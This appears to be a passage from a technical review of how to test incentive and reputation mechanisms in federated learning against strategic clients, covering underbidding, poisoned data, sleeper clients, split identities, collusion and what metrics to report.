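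All settings should be final before the results come in. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) fixes every parameter in advance and tunes none on the test data. In a live auction, the server could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its scoring rules before clients submit anything, as in *FedMark-FM*. Clients could later check that the server had not changed the rules to favour someone.

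### Letting clients choose their bids

A simple way to add profit-seekers to a test is to hold everyone else's bid fixed, try every plausible bid for one client, and record the most it could have gained over an honest bid. Sun and colleagues penalise this gain, called regret, when they train their auction. They do so because their payment rule multiplies a client's own bid by weights that a neural network has learned, so a client might raise its pay just by asking for more.

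The same search would expose the flaw in Zhou and colleagues' AFL, which lets client F in the pool of six gain by bidding above its cost. A tester who runs the search for every client can find a mistake in a truthfulness proof without reading the proof.

A search limited to one round will always reject bidding below cost, so the test of a design that keeps reputations has to compare bidding plans for the whole job. Suppose a client with a cost of 14 per round bids 7 for the first 20 rounds and the server hires it every time. The client loses 140. If the server then hires it in half of the remaining 280 rounds, the client breaks even by bidding 15. In SBRO-FL's test, the server could have afforded three clients at that price.

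The other clients should adapt too. Each can start with a random bid, then mostly repeat the bids that have earned it the most and occasionally try others. After enough rounds, the tester can compare the clients' bids with their costs. The clients may not find the best strategy, so a design that passes the test has only been shown to be safe against clients that search in this way.

### Cheap clients that pass the quality check

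*FedMark-FM* tests what happens to contribution rankings when poisoners do well on the examples used for scoring. Its clients sell collections of text, and the server checks factual claims by looking up evidence in the collections it has bought. Each claim is true, false or undecidable from the evidence, so random guessing gets about a third right.

About 12% of the clients were strategic. Some sold large collections that helped on the validation examples but contained false evidence about the claims in the final test. Others sold copies or used several identities. The table shows final-test accuracy for several ways of choosing clients.

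| How the server ranks clients | 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FedMark-FM* | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.633 |
| Shapley-UCB | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| All equal | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| Estimated Shapley value | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.108 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Amount of data | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Ranking by Shapley value, the measure behind SBRO-FL's reputations, did far worse than guessing because the planted evidence led to wrong answers. Ranking by leave-one-out score or by data quantity led to the purchase of 6, 12 and 24 poisoned collections in the three markets. A server that judged the result on the same examples it used to choose the clients would not have detected the problem. The final test must therefore use examples that play no part in scoring.

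Shapley-UCB comes from *Federated Learning for Data Market* (2024). It favours clients with high past contributions but also gives some preference to those it has seldom tried. With 200 clients, it scored 0.04 lower than *FedMark-FM*. Both scores had margins of error of about 0.11, so the test doesn't show which is better.

Treating all clients as equal worked surprisingly well. The explanation given is that the simulated costs already include a term for risk, which apparently makes risky clients more expensive to hire. A low-bid test concerns the opposite danger, that risky clients are cheap to hire, so the same experiment with poisoners who bid low might give a very different ranking. In a test of cost inflation, the inflating client also submitted a copy of another client's data, so the copying may explain why it failed to win a place.

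### Clients that work well and then stop

In *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025) deal with sleepers, whose behavior they call "cold-start deception". The strategic clients in their framework want to save effort rather than damage the model. Some train lazily or upload old work, and some join only when rewards are high. They can adjust to the payments they receive but can't see one another's reputations.

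The defence scores each client on how closely its update matches the direction of the merged update, how consistently it behaves, and whether it delivers on time. This reputation score affects both the client's pay and its influence on the model. In tests on images, handwriting and hospital records, the defence beat the comparison methods in accuracy, fairness and robustness, even with up to 60% of clients acting strategically.

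Cai and colleagues exclude wrong labels and random noise from their threat model, and their framework pays by reputation rather than by bid. Their test and SBRO-FL's therefore each cover a different half of the problem. A combined test would let a client with a good record keep bidding low while cutting its effort, so that it is cheap and appears reliable.

Sleepers should stop working at different rounds, because a filter that looks for sudden changes will easily catch them if they all stop at round 100. Some should cut their work by a tenth at a time. It is useful to report the profit each sleeper earns over the whole job.

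### Split identities

A test of split identities should begin with crude copies and then make them harder to recognise. The electronic health records study is a good model. From round 10, its fake clients all upload the same random update, and each declares an average amount of data, which gives it the same weight in the merge as an average honest client. In a harder version, each fake client adds its own random noise, so the copies no longer match exactly. In another, each trains properly on 5,000 records from an honest client's data with the labels inverted, so a filter that looks for identical or untrained updates will miss it.

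A server can also group similar clients and credit each group once, but the grouping has to be accurate. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) examines this approach for a family of scores that includes the Shapley value. A badly tuned similarity check did worse than no defence, because it put independent providers into large groups in which fake identities took a bigger share of the credit.

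Suppose an honest client and a cheat each deserve 10, but the server wrongly treats them as one group worth 20 and splits the money equally among the names in it. If each has one name, each still receives 10. If the cheat registers four names, it holds four of the five in the group and receives 16, instead of the 10 it would get under correct grouping. The test should therefore count both the fake names that the server fails to group and the honest clients that it groups wrongly.

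Proofs against identity splitting also need a practical check. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* argues that a participant never gains by splitting into several identities. Each identity collects a small base reward but has to put up a stake at least as large and pay to prove that it is genuine. The rest of the reward depends on the combined update, so splitting doesn't increase it.

The argument counts the stake as a cost, but a client would normally get its stake back. Suppose the base reward and the stake are both 1.0 and the proof of identity costs 0.1. An operator with ten identities collects 10 in base rewards and pays 1.0 for the proofs, so it is 9.0 ahead once the stakes are returned, compared with 0.9 for a single identity. Removing the base reward, or charging more for the proof than the base reward is worth, would remove the profit from extra identities. A simulation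 that tracks each operator's money until the stakes are returned would reveal the problem.

### Colluding clients

Clients can collude on their contributions or on their prices. *FedMark-FM* covers the first kind, in which clients make their data look valuable only in combination. The server hired both members of a colluding pair when there was no limit on the credit a group could earn, and neither when there was. The limit also stopped a group of three.

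Agreement on prices needs a separate test. The tester can repeat the regret search for pairs of clients, choosing both bids to maximise their joint profit, as an operator running both A and B could do under the 2022 auction. With 40 clients, testing all 780 pairs is manageable, but there are 9,880 groups of three, so the tester would need to sample groups of three or more.

### What to measure

A test should report the amount spent alongside accuracy, since a design can improve the model just by paying more. When the more expensive of two designs is more accurate, the tester can rerun the cheaper one with a larger budget to see whether the gap disappears. The computation used for scoring matters too. In the leaderboard that accompanies *FedMark-FM*, the full method reached 0.550 accuracy after 351 evaluations, while treating all clients as equal reached 0.517 without any.

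The clean share is also ambiguous, because it can refer to places, money or influence on the model. If the server hires two clean clients at 14 each and two of the worst at 6 each, the clean clients get half of the places but 70% of the money. The share of influence matters more for accuracy, and FedAvg gives the clean clients half of it if all four clients have equal amounts of data.

The most useful measure of the attackers' success is their profit compared with honest work. Researchers should also check that the simulated attack can succeed, because a test in which cheats never profit, even against a server with no protection, can't show whether the protection works. In *FedMark-FM*, cheats made no profit against the full defences, but they earned 0.035 to 0.075 when the researchers deliberately weakened those defences.

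Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many repeated runs. Each run should give every design the same clients and the same random split of data, so that the tester can compare designs within runs. If the difference between two designs varies by about 2 percentage points from run to run, a little over 30 runs give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point.

### Losing the variety of the data

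A server that always hires the clients with the best records may train on too narrow a range of data. Suppose only two of eight clean clients have examples of a rare disease. If the server picks three of the eight at random each round, it includes at least one of the two about 64% of the time. If it always picks the same three and neither of the two is among them, the model never trains on examples of the disease.

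Contribution-based selection concentrates the work on fewer clients. In *Federated Learning for Data Market*, the server chose five of 20 clients in each of 100 rounds. Random selection spread the places fairly evenly, while contribution-based selection repeatedly chose the clients with the highest scores. This concentration occurred whether or not clients had similar data. The paper presents it as a merit because clients who do more work are paid more, and it may be one for payment. But when clients hold different data, it can leave out whole categories of it.

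SBRO-FL lowers the scores of recently hired clients, which should help preserve variety in the training data by letting the eight clean clients take turns. However, Fei and colleagues divided the data at random in equal shares, so every clean client had much the same mix of images, and their test can't show whether the reduction preserves variety. Too large a reduction can also push the server back towards bad clients. If a clean client's score were halved, its original score would have to be 4.7 times that of one of the worst clients, instead of 2.3 times, to justify its higher price.

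A fuller test would give clients different categories of data, with a few rare ones held by only one or two clients. It could then report:

- **Accuracy by category.** A model that gets 85% right in nine categories and 35% in the tenth still averages 80%.
- **The effective number of clients.** If client $i$ fills a share $p_i$ of all the places, this is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. It equals 8 when eight clients share the work equally and 3 when the same three do all of it.
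- **Whether the server kept the rare specialists.** *FedMark-FM* uses this measure, and the answer depended on the budget. As the budget changed, the server kept a specialist in anywhere from none to two thirds of the runs.

Protections against cheating can reduce variety among the selected clients. One set of tests in *FedMark-FM* measured how much of the needed evidence each method's clients covered, relative to a selection that could see the final test. Only four clients in each market were strategic. With about 200 clients, coverage was 0.91 for *FedMark-FM* and 0.93 for plain Shapley selection. With about 1,000, *FedMark-FM* fell further behind, at 0.53 against 0.63, because its penalties for risk and duplication, which the researchers had not tuned for this measure, also lowered the scores of useful clients.
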